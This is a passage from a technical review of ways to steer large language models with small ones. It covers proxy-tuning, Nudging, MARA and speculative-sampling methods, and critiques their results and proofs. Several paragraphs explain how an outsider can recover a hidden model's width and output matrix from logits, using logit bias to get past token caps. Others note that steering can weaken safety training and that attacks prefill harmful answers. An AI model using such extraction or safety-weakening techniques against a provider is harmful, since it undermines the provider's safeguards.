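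Draft testing fails in the third row because the interface returns log-probabilities only for text that the large model has written, so a user can't submit a small model's draft and get the large model's probability for each token. A company that hosts open-weight models could offer this and everything else in the last row, but customers can use only what it chooses to expose. SpecSteer, which splits the work between a device and the cloud, needs a server that offers this kind of access.

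OpenAI is retiring its older models, which have fewer restrictions. Its *Deprecation notice* scheduled the last listed version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will follow on January 14, 2027, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both. The company is also winding down the service that lets customers tune its models. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Customers who can no longer tune a model have more reason to steer it from outside, but the newer models give them fewer ways to do so.

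### Why a provider might withhold probabilities

OpenAI's guide doesn't explain the restriction. One likely reason is that a rival could use a full list of probabilities to train a cheaper copy of the model, since the list contains much more information than a single chosen token.

Probabilities can also reveal part of a model's design. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies an internal list of d numbers, h, by a fixed matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

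s = Wh.

The result, s, is the list of logits. The number d is the model's width, which providers often keep secret. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the width is 4,000, every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,000 columns of W. An outsider can collect the logits for many varied prompts and count how many of the lists are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The count stops rising at 4,000, which is the width. The lists also determine W, up to an unknown 4,000 × 4,000 matrix. Log-probabilities work just as well, because subtracting one token's value from all the others removes the constant that separates them from logits.

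A cap on the number of tokens slows this down but doesn't always prevent it. If the interface also offers logit bias, and reports the probabilities after applying it, an outsider can use the bias to push any 19 tokens onto a list of 20, then subtract it from the result. Covering the whole vocabulary would take about 2,600 requests per prompt. Someone who only wanted to steer could do the same for just the few tokens with the highest ratios, which would solve the tofu problem but require extra requests. To prevent this, a provider has to withhold the log-probabilities or the logit bias, or report the probabilities as they were before the bias.

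The arithmetic of steering can also weaken a large model's safety training, which gives providers another reason for caution.

### Working with more access, fewer queries or text alone

In *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that providers should give users access to logits. Their method, the Plugin model, needs the large model's logits and a small amount of data from the user's own task. It borrows an idea from classification, where a model can learn to correct for systematic errors in its training labels. Here the large model's choice of token is treated as the faulty label, and the token in the user's data as the correct one. A reweighting model learns the correction and applies it to the large model's probabilities at every token. The researchers report that this worked across several datasets and models, and they give a theoretical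 argument that reweighting is enough to adapt a model to a task. Their case for access is based on what users could do with logits, and it doesn't remove a provider's reasons for withholding them.

Another group accepts that access is expensive and tries to use less of it. Because ordinary proxy-tuning trains the small model alone, the small model may learn changes that the large model doesn't need. A 2024 method called Consistent Proxy Tuning avoids this by training the informed small model so that the combined score,

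s₊ + α(s_L − s₋),

gives the right answer, where α sets the weight of the other two models during training. The small model then learns only what the large one still gets wrong. The drawback is that training requires the large model's logits for every example, and each query costs money.

Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, estimate most of those logits instead of requesting them. They start by choosing about 1 percent of the training examples. An example qualifies only if it differs enough from every example already chosen, both in its embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text) and in the output that the plain small model gives for it. They query the large model on these examples and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from the known values at similar points. For each token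 v, the predicted logit for a new input x is

ŝ_v(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ s_v.

Here s_v contains the large model's logits for that token on the chosen examples, k(x) contains the similarity of x to each of them, and K contains their similarities to one another. The term σ²I, a constant times the identity matrix, allows for noise. The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of known logits, with weights that depend on similarity. A Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and when this passes a threshold, the software queries the large model instead.

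Average accuracy rose from 55.92 percent without tuning to 86.85 percent. Xie and colleagues report that this matched or beat the methods that query the large model throughout training, with 1.38 percent as many queries. The 31-point rise includes whatever the tuned small model could have achieved alone, so it overstates what the combination adds. The savings also apply only to training, because answering a new question still requires adding the large model's logits to those of the small pair. "Black-box" in this work means the weights are hidden but the logits are visible, so the method wouldn't work with GPT-6 Astra.

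*KnowProxy* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the large model's text instead of probabilities. It prompts the large model to write several pieces of relevant knowledge or reasoning about a question, each with a confidence score. It discards the pieces with low scores, then trains a small model to produce the correct answer from the question and the remaining text. Because only text passes between the models, they don't need to share a vocabulary.

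For each new question, the software first decides whether it needs the small model by multiplying the confidence scores for all the pieces of knowledge by the score for the large model's own answer. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the scores are 0.85, 0.95 and 0.87, which multiply to 0.70, and the large model's answer stands. In another, the product is 0.46, and the small model answers instead. The product shrinks as the number of pieces grows, which is a weakness of this rule. Six scores of 0.9 multiply to only 0.53, so a threshold chosen for three scores would be too strict for six.

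Papernotes' *KnowProxy*, a third-party summary of the work, gives average scores on nine reasoning tests, with Llama 3.2 3B as the large model and Llama 3.2 1B as the small one.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Small model tuned directly, used alone | 73.0 |
| Proxy-tuning | 71.9 |
| KnowProxy | 78.2 |
| Large model tuned directly | 81.6 |

Proxy-tuning did slightly worse than the small model alone, as it did with code on Llama 2. With GPT-3.5 as the large model, KnowProxy raised the average from 76.9 to 80.9 percent. The summary isn't fully reliable, though, because its text and table disagree. According to the text, accuracy rises slightly when the software always uses the small model, but in the table the average score is 81.0 percent when the software chooses between models and 80.2 percent when it doesn't.

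The same table suggests that training the small model to use the text matters most. When Lee and colleagues gave it the knowledge without that training, average accuracy on four tests fell from 81.0 to 75.1 percent. The average also fell, to 77.5 percent, when the training text included the large model's proposed answer, apparently because the small model copied mistakes in that answer.

Lee and colleagues also found that a small model trained on text from Llama could work with text from ChatGPT. This is useful when providers retire their models every year or two, since the user may not have to start again with each replacement. But KnowProxy reverses the models' roles, because the small model gives the final answer whenever the large model's confidence is low. That may be acceptable when the answer is a letter or a single word, but a user who wanted help with an essay would get the small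 model's writing.

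## Nudging: replacing tokens only where the large model is unsure

KnowProxy decides once per question whether to use the large model's answer or the small one's. Nudging, which Fei, Razeghi and Singh introduced in *NUDGING* (2024), switches between the models throughout an answer. The large model is an untuned base model, and the small one has already been tuned by its developer to follow instructions. The large model writes until it is unsure of the next token, the small model supplies a word, and the large model resumes. Nudging uses a probability threshold where proxy-tuning uses a probability ratio, so comparing the two tests whether replacing a few tokens works better than reweighting all of them.

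### The algorithm

1. The large model computes its probabilities for the next token. If the top token's probability reaches the threshold, the software adds a token from the large model and repeats this step.
2. Otherwise, the small model reads the question and the answer so far, and writes up to 16 tokens.
3. If the small model finishes the answer within those 16 tokens, the software adds them all and stops.
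4. If it doesn't, the software keeps only the first word and returns to step 1.

Base models often repeat themselves, so the software also discards any long passage from the large model that already appears in the answer and calls the small model instead. The software stops if the small model supplies the same word three times in a row.

The small model supplies a whole word, meaning everything up to the next space, instead of a single token. On arithmetic problems, the small Llama 2 model usually began with the token "Sure", which the large model tended to continue as "Surely", and this usually led to a worse answer. Supplying the whole word gives "Sure," with its comma, which the large model can't turn into "Surely". Whole words also make it easier to combine models with different vocabularies.

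### Evidence for the threshold

Nudging assumes that a base model is unsure at the positions where tuning would change its output. To check this, Fei and colleagues had large tuned models answer 200 questions from each of three tests, then computed the base models' probabilities at every position in those answers. They counted a position as changed by tuning if the tuned model's top token wasn't among the base model's top three.

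For Llama 2 70B on arithmetic, the base model's top probability fell below a threshold of 0.5 at only 11 percent of positions, but these included over 80 percent of the positions where its first choice differed from the tuned model's. Where the top probability was under 0.1, the two models' first choices differed more than 90 percent of the time.

However, the tuned model wrote all the text in this analysis, so the 80 percent figure doesn't show how well the threshold works in actual use. In that setting, the base model writes most of the answer and may drift into passages that a tuned model would never produce.

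The small model also has to supply a suitable word. For Llama 2 and Gemma 2, the large tuned model's first choice at the changed positions was among the small tuned model's top three choices 58 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the test. For OLMo, the range was only 38 to 47 percent.

### Results on base models from 2024

Fei and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B with a 7B model, Gemma 2 27B with a 2B model, and OLMo 7B with a 1B model. The table shows average scores on eleven tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. They compared Nudging with other steering methods on smaller samples because those methods were slow to run.

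| Method | Questions per test | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model alone | Up to 1,000 | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Small tuned model alone | Up to 1,000 | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| Nudging | Up to 1,000 | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| Large model tuned directly | Up to 1,000 | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |
| Nudging | Up to 200 | 58.0 | 70.9 | 42.0 |
| Proxy-tuning | Up to 200 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 36.3 |
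| Averaging the two models' probabilities | Up to 200 | 48.0 | 65.9 | 36.9 |

On the larger samples, Nudging closed 105 percent of the gap to direct tuning for Llama 2, 93 percent for Gemma 2 and 116 percent for OLMo. As with proxy-tuning, a very low starting score makes the gap easier to close. On its own, the small Gemma model would have closed 70 percent of the gap, while the small Llama and OLMo models would have closed only 38 and 23 percent. Most of the gain in the Llama and OLMo families therefore came from combining the models.

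The most striking result was on a task that asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. Gemma 2 27B scored 6.7 percent and the 2B model 4.7 percent, but together they scored 86.0 percent, slightly above the directly tuned 27B model's 82.0 percent. The large model already had most of the ability, since it scored 62.0 percent without the small model when its prompt included three worked examples of helpful answers. The small model's words seem to have led it to use that ability.

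Exact-match scores on this task can also be misleading. The tuned version of Llama 3 70B scored 2.7 percent because it wrote the letters in capitals, and would have scored 94 percent if the scoring had ignored case.

Without the letter task, Nudging's lead over proxy-tuning on Gemma 2 also shrinks from 9.7 points to 4.6, and proxy-tuning was slightly ahead on all three arithmetic tests. Fei and colleagues also restricted proxy-tuning to tokens that appeared in the top 100 of all three models, whereas the original method uses the whole vocabulary. The comparison therefore favours replacement, but it doesn't show whether replacement would beat reweighting with full access to the probabilities.

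Averaging is a useful control because it combines the same two models as Nudging, but at every token. Its average score was 5 to 10 points lower than Nudging's, which suggests that keeping most of the large model's tokens helps. But averaging used only each model's top five probabilities, so this comparison is confounded too.

### Cost and access

The small model usually supplied about 10 percent of the tokens, and only about 5 percent for Gemma 2. Most were formatting or transition tokens such as "Great", "Here" and "1.", while the large base model wrote most of the facts and reasoning. Replacing the small model with a larger one made little difference, but using a larger base model improved the scores substantially.

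Nudging answered 100 arithmetic problems in 286 seconds, while proxy-tuning took 5,330. This 19-fold difference arose mostly because Fei and colleagues called the models through an interface that reprocessed the whole answer at each call, and proxy-tuning calls every model for every token. When the software keeps earlier computations in memory, Nudging adds about 15 percent to the large model's running time. Liu, Han and colleagues measured a modest slowdown for proxy-tuning at 70B, so Nudging's real advantage is probably much smaller.

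Calling the large model through an interface also wastes tokens. The software requests 16 tokens at a time, then discards everything after the first uncertain position. On open-ended instructions, it discarded between 48 and 76 percent of the tokens the large models generated.

Nudging needs less information from the large model than the other methods do, since the probability of the top token is enough. But the large model also has to continue from a partial answer, and OpenAI's current interface has no documented way to request this.

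### Newer base models

The results were weaker with Llama 3. Llama 3 70B, nudged by the tuned 8B model, scored 68.5 percent on the GSM arithmetic test, while the 8B model alone scored 73.3. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Meta's more extensive tuning, which taught the small model mathematics and reasoning as well as how to format an answer. The small model had skills that the large base model lacked, so answers were worse when the base model wrote most of them.

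Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, repeated the test on newer Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, using small models of 1B to 1.7B to steer base models of 8B or 9B. Some combinations did worse than the base model alone, and the Qwen pair did so on all six tests. On samples of 100 arithmetic problems, four pairs from different families scored between 27 and 67 percent, compared with 86 or 87 percent for directly tuned large models.

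Scores tended to be lower when the small model supplied more than about 20 percent of the tokens. Gan and colleagues suggest that a bad replacement can leave the large model less sure of what follows, which leads to more replacements. But when they capped the replacement rate at 15 percent, arithmetic scores fell by 2 to 9 points. A high replacement rate is still a useful warning sign, because a user can measure it on a few questions without marking the answers.

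Gan and colleagues also tried blending the two models' probabilities at uncertain positions instead of replacing the token. The small model's weight is

α = p_S / (p_S + p_L) + 0.1 · P_L(t),

where p_S and p_L are the top probabilities of the small and large models, and t is the small model's top token. The software then picks the token with the highest value of α times the small model's probability plus (1 − α) times the large model's.

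In the original dinner example, with a threshold of 0.8, Nudging would write "tofu", the informed small model's top choice. Blending gives α = 0.42 and probabilities of 49 percent for "chicken", 27 for "pasta" and 24 for "tofu", so it would write "chicken". Blending gives the small model's suggestion less influence than replacement does, which protects the answer from a bad suggestion but also weakens a good one. On the full test sets, blending raised scores by 1 or 2 points in three of nine comparisons, gains that could be due to chance, and made no difference in the other six.

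### When the large model is confident but wrong for the user

Fei and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. At either setting, the vegetarian in the dinner example would get chicken, because the large model's probability of 0.70 is well above the threshold. Without the vegetarian note, the large model has no reason to be less sure about chicken. Low confidence may show where a base model needs general tuning, but it is little help in detecting a preference that the model doesn't know about.

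Raising the threshold would catch more of these cases, but the small model would also write more of the answer. In Fei and colleagues' tests, scores became less reliable when the threshold was above about 0.5.

The problem is greater with remote models, because providers usually offer tuned versions, and tuning makes a model more confident. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this using the effective number of plausible next tokens, which is e raised to the average entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. A model choosing evenly among four tokens has an effective number of four. Tuning reduced the number by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

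If the effective number is 1.2, the geometric mean of the top token's probability must be at least 1/1.2, or 0.83. Yang and colleagues left out the least likely tokens, which held up to 10 percent of the probability, so the figure for the full vocabulary could be as low as 0.75. That is still far above Nudging's usual threshold. When they repeated Nudging with Llama 3 70B as the base model, most replacements came early in the answer, where tuning can remove most of the uncertainty.

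Fei's and Gan's teams ran their tests on untuned large models, so the results don't show how Nudging performs on the tuned models that most people use remotely. A related method does work on tuned models. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) inserted tokens wherever the entropy of a tuned Llama model was high. They chose each token using a reward model, which scores answers for quality, and report better safety, helpfulness and reasoning. The gains were especially large when an attacker had written the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

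This only partly supports Nudging. Lin and Zhang generated several continuations after each insertion and kept the one with the highest reward, so some of the gain may come from selection. For the 8B Llama model, the reward model also had 8B parameters, so that result doesn't show a small model steering a much larger one.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also uses entropy to decide when to intervene, but reweights the large model's probabilities instead of replacing its tokens. It found entropy more reliable for this decision than a token's position in the answer.

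Token-level methods may also have less to improve in a tuned model. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested several methods with reported gains of 10 to 30 points on TruthfulQA with base models. Nudging wasn't among them. On the full test, a small network trained to adjust the logits of a tuned Llama 3 8B model lowered the model's score from 61.1 to 59.1 percent, a difference within the noise. On a sample of 200 questions, asking the model to reason step by step raised its score from 61 to 73 percent.

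### A network that judges every token

An alternative is to check every token, however confident the large model is. MARA, presented in *Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, May 2025), does this with a three-layer network of about 4 million parameters. The network goes through a list of the large model's most likely next tokens, starting with the most likely, until it accepts one. If it rejects all the others, MARA uses the last token on the list.

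Reinforcement learning trains the network on scores that two models give to complete answers, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Training also penalizes the network for moving too far from the large model's probabilities.

By default, MARA's list of candidate tokens stops once their combined probability reaches 0.95. MARA can therefore reject a token to which the large model gives a probability of 0.70, but if the top token alone exceeds 0.95, it is the only candidate and MARA has to use it.

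In tests with a 1B Llama model, 66 to 74 percent of the accepted tokens matched the large model's most likely token. The network selected a different token at the other 26 to 34 percent of positions, far more often than Nudging usually replaces a token.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested seven models with 1B to 8B parameters. Unlike the models Fei and colleagues tested, these were tuned. They counted a win when MARA's answer scored higher on both helpfulness and safety, a loss when it scored lower on both, and a tie otherwise. With Llama 3.1 8B, MARA had 98 wins, 82 ties and 19 losses on one set of safety questions. Across all seven models, wins exceeded losses by 26 to 34 percentage points on average, depending on the test. But the two models that scored these answers had also been used to train the network, so the results show that MARA learned to raise their scores but not whether people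 would prefer its answers.

The network is also often close to guessing. In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that its entropy was frequently near ln 2, the value for a coin flip between accepting and rejecting. So they used its output only when it was relatively confident and the candidate was an uncommon word, which left about half of the tokens unchecked. Compared with MARA, their method's wins exceeded its losses by about 5 percentage points on two tests of general instructions. Intervening at the chosen positions also worked better than intervening at the same number of random ones. They used scoring models from the same family as those used to train the network, so their results have the same weakness.

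A user can't apply MARA to an ordinary remote model, because MARA's network reads the large model's hidden state (the internal list of numbers from which it computes its logits) for the prompt, the answer so far and the candidate token. Commercial interfaces don't return hidden states. Zhu and colleagues note that their version has the same restriction. The network is small enough to run on almost any hardware, but it has to run alongside the large model, either on the user's own server or with the provider's cooperation.

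## Testing a preference-trained model's drafts against the large model

In nudging, the large model does most of the writing. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, August 2025) reverses the roles. A small model trained on human preferences drafts every token, and a test involving the large model's probabilities determines which tokens stay.

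To make the small pair, they first tuned a small model on replies that people had preferred, producing P-. They then trained a copy of P- with direct preference optimization, which uses both the preferred and the rejected replies, to produce P+. The data came from HH-RLHF, a collection of paired conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

Ordinary speculative sampling doesn't work for steering with a preference-trained draft model, because its acceptance test removes the preference from the output. It also becomes slow, because fewer drafts are accepted. When OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, checked drafts from a 125M model, preference training cut the acceptance rate from 0.33 to 0.08. With OPT-13B and a 350M model, the rate fell from 0.42 to 0.13.

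### A test without P+

Li and colleagues changed both the test and the replacement rule:

1. The informed small model writes a few draft tokens.
2. The large model and the plain small model compute their probabilities at each position.
3. Going from left to right, the software accepts a draft token x with probability min(1, P_L(x)/P-(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement in proportion to the positive part of P+(x) · (P_L(x)/P-(x) − 1).
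5. If every token passes, it starts the next draft. Ordinary speculative sampling would add one more token from P_L here, but that token would be unsteered.

The new test comes from putting the target distribution in place of P_L in the ordinary one. The ordinary test divides the desired probability of a token by its probability under the drafting model. With the target at β = 1, and leaving out the normaliser, this gives

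(P_L · P+/P-) / P+ = P_L/P-.

P+ cancels, so a token no longer fails just because preference training raised its probability. It can fail only if the large model assigns it a lower probability than the plain small model does. In the dinner example, the ordinary test passes "tofu" one time in ten (0.05/0.50), while the new test passes it one time in two (0.05/0.10). The preference still affects the output because the drafts are sampled from P+ and the replacement rule uses it.

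### The missing normaliser

According to Li and colleagues, this procedure samples exactly from the optimal distribution for the preference, which here is the target distribution at β = 1. The dinner example shows that it doesn't:

| | Chicken | Pasta | Tofu | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being drafted (P+) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Probability of passing | 1 | 0.833 | 0.50 | |
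| Drafted and accepted | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Added by replacement | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Output | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Target | 0.318 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 1 |

Every replacement is "chicken" because it is the only token to which the large model assigns a higher probability than the plain small model does. The vegetarian is therefore offered chicken half the time instead of just under a third of the time.

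The proof wrongly assumes that P_L times the probability ratio sums to one. In the example, it sums to Z = 0.733. The proof equates the probability of a rejection with the sum of the positive parts of P_L · P+/P- − P+. That sum is 0.033, but the actual probability of a rejection is 0.30. The difference, 0.267, equals 1 − Z, and all of it is added to the probability of chicken. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) uses the same step for ordinary speculative sampling, where it is valid because the large model's own distribution sums to one.

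Z is the average of the ratio P+/P- when the large model chooses the token. If the plain small model chooses it, the average is exactly 1, because P- times P+/P- is P+, which sums to 1 over all tokens. Z therefore differs from 1 only where the large model and the plain small model disagree about tokens that the preference raises or lowers. The procedure is nearly exact at the many positions where the preference is irrelevant, and its errors occur where the preference matters.

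These errors tend to weaken the preference. In the example, Z is below 1 because the large model is less inclined towards tofu than the plain small model. If the large model were instead more inclined towards tofu, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, Z would be 1.667. The procedure would then give chicken 17 percent instead of the target's 10, and tofu 58 percent instead of 75.

Dividing P_L by Z in both rules corrects the procedure. In the original example, chicken and pasta then always pass, and tofu passes 68.2 percent of the time. Accepted drafts therefore contribute 0.20 to the probability of chicken, 0.30 to pasta and 0.341 to tofu. Replacements add 0.118 to chicken and 0.041 to pasta, which gives the correct output probabilities of 0.318, 0.341 and 0.341. The correction also raises the share of drafts that pass from 70 to 84 percent.

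Computing Z requires all three models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every tested position. This would have been easy for Li and colleagues, who ran each experiment on a single processor, but it is harder when P+ depends on private data held on another machine. *SpecSteer* (Lv, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes Z in its derivation of the same test, then replaces it with an adjustable constant.

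However, the theorem is about complete replies. Even with Z restored, the result would be exact only token by token, which is the same approximation that Mitchell and colleagues made.

### Results on HH-RLHF

Li and colleagues tested their inexact procedure on three pairs of models. A 0.5B model called Qwama wrote drafts for Llama 3 8B, and the two smaller OPT models wrote drafts for OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B. Replies had at most 128 tokens. A 7B reward model scored them, and this score is called the gold reward. The reward model was trained on HH-RLHF, which also supplied the drafters' preference data.

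The main alternative was best-of-N, in which the large model writes N complete replies and a reward model picks one. For a fair comparison, Li and colleagues used reward models as small as the drafters. The figures are from a single run of the experiment, and a call is one run of the large model.

| Large model | Method | Gold reward | Large-model calls | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
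| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary sampling | 5.63 | 128 | 6.5 |
| | Ordinary speculative sampling | 5.74 | 58.6 | 7.6 |
| | Best-of-10 | 6.37 | 1,280 | 58.0 |
| | Reward-shifted | 6.14 | 86.2 | 10.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | Ordinary sampling | 3.21 | 128 | 5.5 |
| | Ordinary speculative sampling | 2.00 | 41.7 | 3.1 |
| | Best-of-5 | 3.28 | 640 | 22.7 |
| | Reward-shifted | 3.88 | 115 | 7.8 |
| OPT-13B | Ordinary sampling | 3.13 | 128 | 9.5 |
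| | Ordinary speculative sampling | 3.85 | 108.5 | 14.9 |
| | Best-of-5 | 3.49 | 640 | 69.4 |
| | Reward-shifted | 4.06 | 112.5 | 13.6 |

On Llama, the method achieved 69 percent of best-of-10's improvement with 7 percent of the calls. Two more elaborate search methods scored slightly higher than best-of-10, at 6.44 and 6.41, but needed about 800 calls each. On both OPT models, the method scored highest, though best-of-5 was a weak baseline on OPT-6.7B, improving on ordinary sampling by only 0.07.

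The reported speedups of 2.9 to 5.4 times are relative to best-of-N. The method took 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling. Its drafts saved few calls on the OPT models, where it needed 115 and 112.5 calls for replies of up to 128 tokens.

The scores for ordinary speculative sampling raise doubts about the OPT results. Ordinary speculative sampling preserves the large model's distribution, so its scores should differ from those of ordinary sampling only by chance. On OPT-6.7B, the scores of these two methods differ by 1.21, nearly twice the reward-shifted method's gain of 0.67. On OPT-13B, ordinary speculative sampling gained 0.72 without any steering, and the reward-shifted method scored only 0.21 higher than that. Either the single run was very noisy or the implementation wasn't exact. The Llama result is more convincing because the discrepancy is 0.11 and the gain is 0.51.

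### Whether the drafters had learned the preference

The method assumes that the probability ratio reflects the preference. If it does, P+ should score higher than P- when each writes alone. Li and colleagues report the following gold rewards:

| Small model | Before any tuning | Tuned on preferred replies (P-) | Preference-trained (P+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwama-0.5B | 4.29 | 3.49 | 3.75 |
| OPT-125M | 3.46 | 3.55 | 3.18 |
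| OPT-350M | 3.35 | 3.59 | 3.45 |

Preference training raised Qwama's score but lowered the scores of both OPT models. After it, Qwama and OPT-125M both scored lower than they had before any tuning. Yet the OPT pairs produced the larger gains when they steered a large model. If a ratio makes a small model's replies worse, it is hard to see how it would improve a large model's replies by conveying the preference.

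Another measure, implicit reward accuracy, usually means how often a model's probabilities favour the preferred reply over the rejected one. The preference-trained Qwama scored 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

Part of the OPT results may also have a simpler explanation. After tuning on preferred replies, the 125M and 350M models scored 3.55 and 3.59 on their own, higher than best-of-5 and the large models they were paired with. Letting a small model write more of the reply could therefore raise the score whether or not the test works as intended. This can't explain the Llama result, because Qwama scored far below Llama at every stage of training.

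Li and colleagues also tried raising P+ to a power in the replacement rule. The theory requires a power of 1, and a power of 0 would remove P+ from the rule. With OPT-13B, a power below 0.5 scored best. They present this as a practical way to deal with an imperfectly trained drafter, which is reasonable, but the best version is then further from the one their theorem describes.

As further evidence that the method approaches the optimum, they compare its score of 6.14 on Llama with the scores of two versions of Llama 3 8B that other developers had tuned directly, 4.85 and 5.62. But the untuned Llama had scored 5.63, so by this measure direct tuning had produced no improvement for steering to match. A high reward also wouldn't show that the output follows the optimal distribution, which balances reward against departure from the large model.

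Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily check their assumption about the drafter because the true reward is unknown. They add that results depend on the details of the drafter's training, and that a drafter trained for one task may do badly on others.

### Choosing among candidate steps

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, avoid the missing normaliser by choosing among several drafts. Their method, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, works on whole steps of a solution, each ending in a blank line. The preference comes from a separate reward model that scores partial solutions, so the method needs only a plain small model:

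1. The small model writes n candidates for the next step.
2. The reward model gives each candidate y a reward r(y) between 0 and 1, and the large model computes its probability in a single run.
3. The software computes an adjusted reward, r(y) + (1/β) · log(P_L(y)/P-(y)).
4. It picks one candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to β times the adjusted reward.
5. If the chosen candidate's adjusted reward is at least 0.5, the software keeps it. Otherwise the large model writes n new candidates, and the software picks one in the same way using the plain reward.

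The weight in the fourth step equals exp(βr) · P_L/P-. The small model writes y with probability P-(y), so multiplying this probability by the weight gives P_L · exp(βr), the optimal distribution before normalisation. The software divides each weight by the sum of all n weights. This sum estimates the normaliser, and the estimate improves as n grows.

The same idea would work for the dinner example. If P+ writes the drafts and the log probability ratio is the reward, P+ cancels again and each draft's weight is P_L/P-. Picking between two drafts gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42 for chicken, pasta and tofu, which are closer to the target than the 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 from Li and colleagues' procedure. The remaining error shrinks as the number of drafts increases.

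An example from Geuter and colleagues shows why the large model's probabilities are useful. In a mathematics problem, the small model rounded 233/43 to 5.5 instead of about 5.42. The reward model scored this step 0.998, but the adjusted reward was only 0.148 because the large model assigned the step a probability about 24 million times lower than the small model did. The software rejected the step, and the large model supplied the correct value. The adjustment can also lead the software to reject correct steps that the large model would have worded differently.

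### What the guarantees cover

Geuter and colleagues prove that the output of the selection step comes within a KL divergence of ε from the optimal distribution if the number of candidates is at least

n = ((χ² + 1) · exp(2β · r_max) − 1) / (exp(ε) − 1).

Here r_max is the highest possible reward, and χ² measures how far the large model's distribution is from the small model's. For χ² = 2, β = 1, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, about 200 candidates are enough. But the experiments used β = 20, for which the formula gives about 7 × 10^18 candidates. Geuter and colleagues tried at most 256. They say the bound may be loose and advise against using it to choose settings.

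This theorem also leaves out the fifth step, in which the large model takes over after a rejection. A second theorem includes that step and shows that, under some further assumptions, the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. At β = 20, however, the constant in this second result includes a factor of about 485 million. The theorems therefore show that the method approaches the optimum as the number of candidates grows, but they provide little information about its accuracy with 16 or 256 candidates.

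The experiments used five sets of mathematics and science questions. In the Qwen2.5 pair, a 1.5B model wrote drafts for a 7B model, and in the Qwen3 pair, a 1.7B model wrote them for a 14B model. The table includes an earlier method, reward-guided speculative decoding, which keeps any draft with a high enough reward without using the large model's probabilities. The times are seconds per step multiplied by the average number of steps, and the two pairs ran on different processors.

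| Method | Candidates per step | Qwen2.5, correct (%) | Seconds per question | Qwen3, correct (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model with selection | 16 | 57.8 | 5.4 | 58.5 | 26.4 |
| Reward-guided speculative decoding | 16 | 58.7 | 6.3 | 60.9 | 27.8 |
| Guided speculative inference | 16 | 60.0 | 8.2 | 66.9 | 33.3 |
| Large model with selection | 16 | 62.1 | 9.9 | 69.4 | 45.1 |
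| Large model alone | 1 | 58.2 | 3.6 | 67.5 | 13.7 |

With 16 candidates, the method recovered much of the large model's advantage over the small one, especially for Qwen3, and took 17 to 26 percent less time than selecting among the large model's own candidates. The earlier method accepted 97 to 98 percent of the drafts, so it did little better than the small model.

The Qwen3 results in the last row are less favourable. The large model writing a single candidate per step was as accurate as guided speculative inference with 16 candidates, and more than twice as fast. Even 256 candidates raised the method's average only to 67.2 percent. The method speeds up selection, but for this pair, a user who could run the large model would have done as well without drafts or selection. With Qwen2.5, the time savings disappeared as the number of candidates grew. The method took about as long as selection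 with the large model at 64 candidates, and about 15 percent longer at 256.

Running the reward model also took a lot of compute, because it had 7B parameters, as many as the larger Qwen2.5 model, and had to score every candidate. The questions in these tests had correct answers, but a user steering toward a personal preference would also need a reward model that reflects that preference.

### Drafts from several small models

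Selection works poorly if the small model rarely writes the steps that the large model is likely to write, because weighting can only choose among the candidates drafted. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (Rowan and Khisti, 2026) extends the method to several drafting models to reduce this risk. The drafters then need to cover the large model's likely steps only as a group, so one can be good at mathematics and another at code.

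The weights have to account for different models having written the candidates. Rowan and Khisti favour dividing the large model's probability for a candidate by the average of all the drafters' probabilities for it, whichever drafter wrote it. They prove that this choice minimises their upper bound on the divergence from the optimal distribution when every drafter contributes equally, though it may not minimise the divergence itself. They also used β = 20, so their bound has the same enormous factor as Geuter and colleagues'.

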